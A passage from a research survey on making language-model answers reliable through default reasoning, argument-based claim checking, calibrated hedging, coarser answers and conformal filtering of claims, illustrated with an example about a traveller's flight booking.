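A developer could reduce such errors by allowing only one form of rule, such as "If X, then normally Y, unless Z", and by checking each translation. Xiu and Liu ran a similar check when they reworded their problems, keeping a new version only if a model judged it equivalent to the original in at least three of four attempts. Showing users the rule behind an inference would also help, because most people could spot a reversed exception in plain English.

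### Having models write the exceptions

A checker also needs rules that state when a default fails. A model could propose these rules from examples. In Batzoglou's ABD benchmark, a model sees several small artificial worlds and writes one rule to identify the individuals that violate a default in them. The Z3 solver checks the rule and counts how many individuals it exempts, because a model could otherwise pass by exempting everyone.

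Batzoglou gave 600 problems to 11 models and also checked each rule on five worlds the model hadn't seen. A rule counted as valid only if it worked in every world. Rule size is the average number of symbols in valid rules.

| Model | Valid on worlds shown | Valid on new worlds | Rule size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 11.0 |
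| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 65.9 |

GPT-5.4 made the fewest unnecessary exceptions on the worlds it saw, but it did so by using long rules that mostly failed on new worlds. Across the models, valid rules longer than the one used to generate the problem worked on new worlds only 28% of the time, compared with 85% for other valid rules. Even the rules that worked on new worlds usually exempted about one more individual than necessary in each, on top of the unnecessary exceptions they had already made.

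The same thing could happen with travel records. If three passengers missed their flights, and all three had booked on a Tuesday and paid by card, the rule "People take the flights they book, unless they booked on a Tuesday and paid by card" would fit those cases but be useless for predicting whether anyone else will miss a flight. A solver can confirm that the rule is consistent with its records, but a developer would have to test it on other passengers to find out that it is wrong.

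Missing facts make this harder. In 162 of the problems, the model didn't know whether some relationships held, and its rule had to work either way. Most models wrote rules that worked either way on the worlds shown, but no model's rules worked on the new worlds in more than 71% of these problems. Since real files always leave out some facts, this result is probably the most relevant to a claim checker.

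Programs are better at catching exceptions that are too broad. Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, who created the DeFAb tasks, tested their verifier on 36 cases with a deliberately broad exception. The exception blocked other valid predictions in 34 of them, and the verifier rejected it in all 34.

### Weighing arguments for and against a claim

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduces a different kind of checker, the ArgLLM. The language model writes an argument for a claim and an argument against it, then gives each a strength between 0 and 1. In a deeper version, it also argues for and against those arguments. A fixed formula then calculates the strength of the claim.

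Arguments on the same side with strengths v₁, v₂ and so on have a combined strength of

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)...

Let S be the combined strength of the supporting arguments, A that of the attacking arguments and b the claim's initial strength. If S is greater than A, the final strength is

b + (1 − b)(S − A),

and otherwise it is b − b(A − S).

Suppose the claim that Maya flew starts with a strength of 0.5. The booking supports it with strength 0.8, and the fact that people sometimes miss flights counts against it with strength 0.3. Its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. ArgLLMs accept a claim when its final strength is above 0.5, so they accept this one.

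In one example, the model rejected the true claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, both when asked directly and when told to reason step by step. As an ArgLLM, the same model accepted the claim because it gave a strength of 0.85 to the supporting argument, that the works were controversial, and only 0.70 to the opposing argument, that the claim lacked precise historical records. Our procedure would not count the opposing argument as a defeater, because a lack of records gives no reason to think the ban didn't happen.

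On average, though, ArgLLMs were no more accurate than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. With GPT-4o mini, they scored 81% on claims about common misconceptions (against 79% for step-by-step reasoning), 74% on claims that need several steps of general knowledge (against 75%) and 71% on medical claims (against 72%). The ArgLLM scores also depended on the model's initial confidence in each claim. When every claim started at 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points.

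The advantage of ArgLLMs is that users can correct them. In one case, a user who noticed a fallacy in the argument against a claim could lower that argument's strength from 0.9 to 0.5, which would correctly change the verdict from false to true. Freedman and colleagues prove that strengthening an argument for a claim never lowers the claim's final strength under their formula. Nobody can guarantee this for a model that simply reads an objection and answers again.

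Later systems mostly change where the strengths come from. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) compares ways of measuring a model's confidence in its arguments. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several models, and *ART* (2026) has a judge model compare arguments in pairs.

In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) added a verdict of "uncertain" for claims with a final strength between one third and two thirds. They also trained a model to score arguments so that the formula would give the right verdict more often. The table shows results with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Guessing would score 33%.

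| Method | Balanced set of claims | Real-world claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no training | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct answer, best training method | 65.9% | 48.5% |
| Arguments, untrained scores | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Arguments, trained scores | 67.7% | 46.0% |

Training the scores made the method competitive with direct answers. But the arguments still came from the model's own knowledge and didn't have to cite a document, so a fabricated fact could support a claim just as well as a real one.

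The formula can also give contested and unsupported claims the same strength. If the arguments on both sides are equally strong, the claim keeps its initial strength of 0.5, as it would with no arguments. A developer would need to look at the arguments to tell whether the evidence on Maya's trip conflicts or is missing.

In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) tested such methods with a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On six collections of debates and discussions, ArgLLMs predicted 65 to 66% of the outcomes correctly, while the same model answering directly got 74%. ArgRAG, a related method that treats retrieved passages as arguments, got 62 to 64% on real-world claims, while the model got 77 to 78% when it just read the same passages.

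Han and colleagues' own method for retrieved evidence is closer to our procedure. A language model identifies which passages contradict each other and scores their credibility. In each contradictory pair, the more credible passage attacks the less credible one. A program then computes the grounded extension, and the model answers after seeing all the passages, their scores and which ones the program accepted. When asked whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus, the model at first answered yes, apparently relying on a headline. The body of the same report attributed the tear to vomiting and was scored as more credible, so it defeated the headline, and the model then correctly answered no.

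On a benchmark of conflicting web pages, this method raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3%. Credibility scores alone gave 78.5%, and the list of accepted passages alone gave 76.7%, so the argumentation helped only in combination with the scores. The full method beat another baseline by 8.5 points on questions where the program rejected at least one passage and by 2.5 points on the rest. This difference is expected, because a method for resolving conflicts can add little when the evidence agrees.

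When two contradictory passages are equally credible, the program lets neither attack the other, so it may accept both, which would be a problem in our procedure. To detect contested claims, a checker should have such passages attack each other, which keeps both out of the grounded extension unless another argument settles the conflict.

None of these fact-checking methods makes explicit the default that connects the evidence to the claim. LLM-ASPIC+ (Han et al., 2025) comes closer because it extracts preferences between rules before computing a grounded extension.

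### Invented defaults

A model can make up a rule to justify a made-up claim, such as a seat number. Tachmazidis, Batsakis and Antoniou (2024), in *Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models*, saw GPT-4o, now an old model, make up rules. They gave it small sets of rules about imaginary beings called Arkons, with names such as A0000002. In one response, it used the statement that A0000002 is "typically an Arkon", which was not in the input. In another, it reached the wrong conclusion by using a rule it had not been given. The experiment shows that models can invent defaults, but it was too small to show how often they do.

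Our procedure would treat an invented default the same as a real one. The best protection is to get defaults from somewhere other than the answer under review. An airline could estimate from its own records how often passengers take the flights they book. In medicine, experts could approve rules taken from clinical guidelines. When no such source exists, a developer could ask a separate model a general question, such as where passengers on morning flights normally sit. Because the question doesn't mention Maya or her seat, the model would be unlikely to answer "14C".

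However, an approved list would always be incomplete. If it contained 90% of the defaults people rely on, only about 73% of inferences that needed three defaults would pass, assuming the gaps were independent. The checker would label the rest unsupported and drop them, and a short enough list would lead back to literalism. When the checker finds no listed default for a claim, it should therefore query the claim and suggest a new rule for review. This is slow at first, but each approved rule would cover many later claims.

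### Exceptions that nobody listed

The checker would also miss any defeater that its rules don't cover. If Maya's file records that snow closed the airport on 3 March, but no rule connects closed airports with missed flights, the checker would still label her trip default-supported.

Language models could help here because they can identify exceptions such as closed airports without anyone writing a rule. A developer could ask a model to find anything in the file that casts doubt on the trip and require it to quote the relevant line. The quotation would prevent the model from inventing a defeater, although it could still misjudge whether a real line matters. If the model found a defeater, the program would withdraw the conclusion automatically.

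The evidence on whether this would work is mixed. GPT-5-mini was good at recognising defeating facts but bad at acting on them, which suggests that a program should do the revising. But Gemma 4 31B became much worse at recognising such facts when it had to label them before answering, as a checker would require.

### Stereotypes as defaults

Some defaults are harmful even when they are statistically accurate. In many countries most nurses are women, so a checker with the default "nurses are normally women" would approve a summary that called an unnamed nurse "she". A default that predicts whether someone will repay a loan from their neighbourhood or nationality could do much more damage.

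People also accept generalisations that are true of very few members of a group. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" sounds right, although the great majority don't. A model that turned every such sentence into a default would conclude that a particular mosquito was infected. It could likewise conclude that a person was a criminal because they belonged to a minority that the news mostly mentions in connection with crime.

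Smith's account of normality gives a principled reason to reject some of these rules. A missed flight needs an explanation but a male nurse doesn't, so the statistics about nurses don't give normic support to "she". But someone who holds a stereotype may feel that an exception to it needs explaining, so this test can reproduce the prejudice it is meant to exclude.

A more dependable reply is to ban defaults that infer a person's character, abilities or conduct from their social group. Reviewers would also have to look for proxies such as names and postcodes. They can do this with an explicit list, but they have no rule to inspect when a model draws the same inference internally. The ban would prevent some accurate guesses, but writing "the nurse" or "they" usually omits nothing the reader needs.

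### How hard the computation is

In the worst case, computing what follows by default is harder than ordinary logical reasoning. A problem is in NP if a program can quickly check a proposed solution, and in coNP if it can quickly check a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ, also written NP^NP, contains the problems that would be in NP if the program could get instant answers to NP problems. Π₂ᵖ is related to Σ₂ᵖ as coNP is to NP. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class.

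| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is the claim in at least one extension? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is it in every extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| The same two questions, with rules built only from simple statements and their negations | NP-complete and coNP-complete |
| Does the claim follow in defeasible logic? | Linear time |

Georg Gottlob published the first two results in 1992, for default logic without "all" and "some". Reasoning in this logic is hard because a program may have to try many combinations of defaults, and checking whether a single combination is consistent can itself require a long search. When the statements are simple, as in Xiu and Liu's problems, the consistency check becomes easy and only the search through combinations remains hard.

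Defeasible logic limits the rules further, and Michael Maher showed in 2001 that without variables its computation time grows only in proportion to the size of the rules. Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez use it in their verifier. As Tachmazidis and colleagues set out, a claim follows defeasibly if it is certain, or if it passes these tests:

- Some rule for the claim applies.
- The opposite is not certain.
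- Every rule against the claim either has a condition that provably fails or loses to a stronger rule for the claim that does apply.

The reason a claim fails these tests suggests its verdict. If no rule for the claim applies, it is unsupported. If a rule applies but a stronger one opposes it, the claim is defeated, and if neither rule is stronger, the claim is contested. Defeasible logic also has rules that block a conclusion without supporting the opposite. We need one when someone has copied Maya's booking from another passenger's record.

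Even the harder versions would be manageable for a file like Maya's, because few rules apply to one traveller. Calling the language model takes more time. MultiLogicNMRer needs 100 to 200 model calls for a problem with about ten rules, which would be far too slow for checking every sentence of a chat reply. A system that used the model only to find evidence and defeaters, and left the logic to a program, would need far fewer calls.

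Deciding what to ask the user can be harder than computing a verdict. *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ Under Incomplete Information* shows that deciding whether further information could still change a claim's status is coNP-complete, and that deciding whether a particular piece of information is relevant is NP^NP-complete. An assistant could reduce the computation by asking only about the exceptions attached to the default it has just used. For Maya's trip, it would ask whether she cancelled.

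## Hedged, coarser and partial answers

Once a checker has classified Maya's trip as default-supported, the assistant can write that she probably flew, make a less specific claim, or leave out the doubtful part, as HALT does. Each option gives the reader more information than no answer would.

### Matching the wording to the model's consistency

Most studies in this section count any false answer as a hallucination. Yona and colleagues propose a narrower definition that covers only confident errors. Under this definition, a wrong answer that begins "I'm not sure, but it may be" would count as a hypothesis.

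They call their goal faithful uncertainty, meaning that the confidence a model expresses in words matches its intrinsic confidence, which is roughly how consistently it would give the same answer. The model should write "I am confident" only if it would answer the same way when asked again, and "I am uncertain" only if it could well give a conflicting answer.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use this measure for an answer with N claims:

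F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |D − C|

For each claim, C is the share of the model's sampled answers that don't contradict it, and D is how certain the wording sounds to a reader, from 0 to 1. Suppose 12 of 20 sampled answers agree on a date and the other 8 contradict it. Stating the date without a hedge gives D = 1 and C = 0.6, so F is 0.6. Adding "likely", which readers take to mean about 55 to 70%, brings F close to 1.

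Yona and colleagues think faithfulness is easier to achieve than eliminating errors, because it depends only on the model and not on the world. A faithful model has to detect how consistent its own answers are, but not which of them are false. They acknowledge that a model could instead learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure.

Hedging also avoids the utility tax. A model that is 60% sure of every answer can give them all with a warning instead of withholding them all. The warning doesn't help the reader identify the wrong ones, so hedging is better than silence only if the reader can use an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

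Hedges are informative only if they vary with the model's confidence in each answer. Yona and colleagues argue that attaching the same warning to every answer would be useless, even if the warning matched the model's overall error rate.

### Training models to hedge faithfully

Researchers score a model by averaging F within each band of confidence and then across the bands. A perfect score is 1, and a model scores about 0.5 if its wording is unrelated to its confidence.

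Eikema and colleagues found that three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Asking for hedges in the prompt raised the scores only to 0.55–0.59. The researchers then sampled ten answers to each training question, added a hedge to each answer according to how often the others contradicted it, and fine-tuned the models on these hedged answers. Scores rose to 0.71–0.79. The largest model's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points across three sets of questions.

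Some of the resulting answers are odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the largest model replied that it was "unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". This may accurately reflect the model's low consistency, but "I don't know" would have been clearer.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead. Their model gives each sentence a numerical confidence and receives a reward when this matches its consistency. It also predicts how faithful its numbers are, and training gives extra weight to the more faithful answers for which this prediction was accurate. Another model then turns the numbers into hedges.

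The table shows faithfulness and the share of right answers, averaged over ten datasets. *MetaFaith* (2025) is a prompting method.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60, 31% | 0.54, 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67, 28% | 0.63, 51% |
| Eikema and colleagues' fine-tuning | 0.66, 31% | 0.67, 38% |
| Liu and colleagues' full method | 0.82, 41% | 0.83, 57% |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 with the MetaFaith prompt, so the two small models became more faithful than much stronger ones, partly because their training directly targeted this kind of measure. But GPT-5 got 69% of the questions right, so many people would still find it more useful. Liu and colleagues revised the scoring method, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier 0.71 to 0.79.

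All these scores rely on a model to judge how certain the wording sounds, which could distort them. The distortion is probably modest for short answers, where *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between one such judge and human ratings.

### Consistent answers that still need a hedge

A model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time, and wording that faithfully reflects the model's confidence would then present it as certain. Yona and colleagues call these cases "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can correct them.

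Default conclusions raise a similar problem. A model that reads Maya's booking may conclude every time that she flew to Denver, so C = 1. "Maya flew to Denver" then scores 1, while "Maya very likely flew to Denver", with D = 0.85, scores 0.85, even though 15% of such passengers don't fly. The measure therefore gives a higher score to the answer that leaves out the uncertainty.

The original proposal concerns factual questions that a model answers from memory, so this criticism of it isn't fair. But a developer who wants a model to hedge default conclusions appropriately needs an estimate of how often the default holds, and the model's consistency doesn't provide one.

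### Trading precision for accuracy

A model can also reduce its risk of error by making a less specific claim. Ellinger and Groh (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* that "probably March 10, 1879" does not show whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. "In 1879" is less informative but makes clear how much the model is claiming.

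People also adjust the precision of what they report from memory to balance accuracy against informativeness, as Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found. Yaniv and Foster studied the same trade-off from the listener's side in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995).

*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes an experiment in which people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. One was 140 to 150 and the other was 50 to 300. Although the researchers told them that the correct number was 159, 90% preferred the narrower estimate, which did not include it.

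People also give overly narrow estimates themselves. In the 1997 work, one group of students was asked for ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer, but only 43% of the ranges did. These ranges were hardly wider than those of another group, who answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. A post co-written by Matthew Mandelkern argues that we shouldn't simply blame overconfidence for such results, because people want their guesses to be informative as well as accurate.

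The trade-off between being informative and being right is hardest for people who know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that such people often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, even when they could choose any level of precision. They could avoid the conflict when "don't know" was an option. A language model that knows little may also have no answer that is both informative and likely to be right. In that case, abstaining is reasonable.

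### A numerical example

Ellinger and Groh score an answer by how far it narrows the possibilities. If W is the width of the initial range, w the width of the answer and w₀ the width of the most precise answer, then a correct answer scores

G = log(W/w) / log(W/w₀).

A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0.

Suppose the date on Maya's booking is smudged. We know the year, so W is 365 days, and the most precise answer is a single day. The probabilities below are invented.

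| Answer | Width | G | Chance of being right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 1 day | 1 | 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |
| Early March | 10 days | 0.61 | 90% | 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 |
| March | 31 days | 0.42 | 98% | 0.41 − 0.02 = 0.39 |
| Some time this year | 365 days | 0 | 100% | 0 |

"3 March" is a better answer than silence, but "early March" is better than both. If the other probabilities stay the same, the exact date becomes the best answer once its chance of being right exceeds about 72%. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that the formula doesn't account for why someone is asking. "Early March" may be enough for someone planning a meeting but is useless to someone picking Maya up from the airport.

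Making a claim less specific works well when a model would otherwise fabricate a detail. For example, instead of inventing "seat 14C", an assistant could write "a seat on the plane", which follows by default from the booking.

Coarser answers work badly for the trip itself. Maya may not have travelled at all, so "she flew to Colorado" is hardly safer than "she flew to Denver". The natural safer claim is that she had a booking, but this only repeats the file, as literalism would require. A default conclusion usually needs a hedge or a reason instead.

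### Training models to choose the level of detail

Ellinger and Groh asked four models for dates and places of birth and death, sampling 20 answers to each question. They found the most specific value that at least 16 answers shared, such as just the year if the answers gave different days, and trained the model to give that value. If the answers had too little in common, they trained it to reply "I don't know".

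The table compares this with the original model and with the best fixed rule, such as never giving an answer more precise than a year. The researchers chose the fixed rule after seeing the test results, which makes it harder to beat. Scores are multiplied by 100.

| Model | Dates: original, fixed rule, trained | Places: original, fixed rule, trained |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −74, 3, 3 | −34, −8, 10 |
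| Ministral 3 3B | −24, 15, 30 | −12, −4, 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20, 29, 38 | −19, −8, 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −3, 30, 16 | 19, 19, 17 |

Training helped the three smaller models on both dates and places, usually more than the fixed rule did. Gemma, the largest, improved on dates but would have done better with the fixed rule, and it got slightly worse on places. On other kinds of question, Gemma often gave a wrong answer after training where it had abstained before.

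Answers that graders mark as wrong can still be partly right. When the fixed rule limited Ministral's dates to the year, its accuracy rose from 38% to 75%, so it often had the right year but the wrong day or month.

### Removing claims until a guarantee is met

For longer answers, developers can use conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting a threshold that guarantees a maximum error rate. As *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied it by splitting answers into claims and removing those with low confidence. The method works as follows:

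1. Collect some calibration answers whose claims people have checked, and give every claim a confidence score.
2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are true.
3. Sort these thresholds. With 99 answers and a target of 90%, take the 90th lowest.
4. In each new answer, remove every claim that scores below this threshold.

If the new answer comes from the same population as the calibration answers, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs, so there is at least a 90% chance that every remaining claim is true.

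The guarantee holds on average over all questions, so the error rate could be much higher on one subject. A method can also meet the guarantee by deleting nearly everything.

The guarantee is hard to meet for long answers because it covers all the claims together. If an answer has ten independent and equally reliable claims, each must be about 99% reliable for all ten to be true 90% of the time. A default conclusion with an 85% chance of being true would rarely be kept.

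The result also depends on what the ground truth includes, because Mohri and Hashimoto count a claim as true only if the ground truth entails it. If it includes where each passenger actually went, "She flew to Denver" is true for most passengers like Maya. If it includes only each passenger's file, the claim always counts as an error, and the threshold will tend to rise until such claims disappear.

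Removing claims separately can also break an argument, since a later step may depend on a claim that the filter deleted. The 2025 work on coherent factuality therefore maps which claims depend on which and requires the remaining claims to make sense together. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that this assumes access to the true dependencies, which may be unavailable in practice.

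*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes a way to sample answers whose claims have high confidence, which avoids deleting claims from a finished answer. These answers met the factuality target and were much more useful than filtered ones, especially when claims depended heavily on each other.

### Generalising claims instead of deleting them

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) rewrite a doubtful claim so that it covers more of the model's possible answers. They sample many answers to a question, start with the most common one and add similar ones to form larger and larger sets. A model then writes a claim describing each set, and they use a statistical test to choose how general the claim must be to reach a target accuracy.

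They also trained a model to do this rewriting in a single step. It left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level. But it changed the date in "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to just 1994, and at a stricter level to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". The last version is almost worthless, but a test that measures only accuracy wouldn't show that.

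In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) measure how much information a claim keeps when it is made less specific. They use the share of comparable things the claim could describe, where a smaller share means more information. Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. On a scale where 0 is no information and 1 identifies a single person, "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28.

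One method replaces each doubtful claim with the most specific version in which the model has enough confidence. Tests on five models compared this with deleting doubtful claims, averaging the rate of false claims over different amounts of retained information. The average was about 21% lower than with deletion on biographies and 13% lower on questions from LongFact, a collection of prompts that call for long factual answers.

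Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, give the clearest figures for how much content such methods remove. They applied several filters to the same set of GPT-5.4 answers to 2,280 LongFact prompts. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Claims kept | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 11,705 | about 10,800 | about 900 |
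| Abstain on whole answers | 7,365 | about 7,240 | about 130 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | about 10,690 | about 130 |
| Delete or generalise doubtful claims | 11,085 | about 10,940 | about 150 |

For the same reduction in errors, abstaining on whole answers lost a third of the supported claims, while deleting individual claims lost only about 1%. Generalising restored about 260 claims in a less specific form, most of them supported. Judging each claim separately therefore helped more than generalising did.

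These losses are far smaller than the utility lost on factual questions, probably because the filter could compare claims with evidence and 92% of the original claims were already supported. Huang and colleagues chose thresholds to keep unsupported claims below 10%, but don't offer a full conformal guarantee.

### How people respond

Yona and colleagues consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers and may see hedging as incompetence. They reply that a model can mark only the doubtful part of an answer, such as a date or a line of code, and that their proposal isn't meant for creative work. The United Nations experiment suggests the objection is serious, since most people preferred a precise answer even when they knew it was wrong.

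In a preference test by Goren and colleagues, model judges compared 100 pairs of original and less specific answers. They preferred the less specific answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21. For GPT-5.2's answers, however, they preferred the original in 12 pairs and the less specific version in only 3. In many of those 12 pairs, the less specific version omitted detail without being noticeably more accurate. A human annotator agreed with the majority of the judges on 25 of 30 pairs.

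The style of hedging also matters. Human raters found Liu and colleagues' hedges more helpful than those from Eikema and colleagues' method in 95% of comparisons and more natural in 98%. But both kinds of answer were hedged, so the test doesn't show whether people would prefer answers without hedges.

Hedging is worthwhile only if people act on it sensibly. According to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), recent experiments show that how much people rely on a model depends on how confident it appears, and that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve people's accuracy.

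*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a large experiment in which people made decisions with a model's help. Showing uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the model more but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Showing uncertainty for relations made them click fewer links and search the web less. Some people apparently treated the uncertainty display as a substitute for checking.

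### Confidence phrases and reasons

An assistant can mark Maya's trip as uncertain in two ways:

- "Maya very likely flew to Denver."
- "Maya booked the flight, so she presumably flew unless she cancelled."

The phrase "very likely" conveys only how confident the assistant is. The longer sentence also gives the reason for the conclusion and something that would defeat it.

This matters when the reader knows something the assistant doesn't. Suppose a colleague remembers that Maya cancelled. After reading "very likely", the colleague can't tell whether the assistant overlooked the cancellation or saw it and also found a later booking. The longer sentence shows that the conclusion depends on the original booking and doesn't account for a cancellation, so the colleague can drop the conclusion without asking again.

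A reader can also check the reason the assistant gives for its conclusion. If the booking turns out to belong to another passenger, the reader knows that the assistant has no reason left. The reader couldn't tell this from a number such as 85%.

But giving reasons makes an answer longer, and no sentence can list every exception. "Presumably" is also vague about probability, so someone making an important decision may need both the reason and a numerical probability. If the model has invented the default, readers might trust a weak conclusion more because it comes with a reason.

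None of these user studies compares confidence phrases with reasons of this kind, so the case for giving reasons rests mainly on what a reader could do with them. But more detailed information about uncertainty can make people less careful, as the drop in checking in the 2026 experiment suggests.

Researchers could test whether reasons help more than confidence phrases by giving two groups the same conclusions, one group with confidence phrases and the other with grounds and exceptions. Both groups would then learn a new fact that defeats the conclusion in some cases and is irrelevant in others. If reasons help more, the group that received them should withdraw more of the defeated conclusions and keep more of the others.
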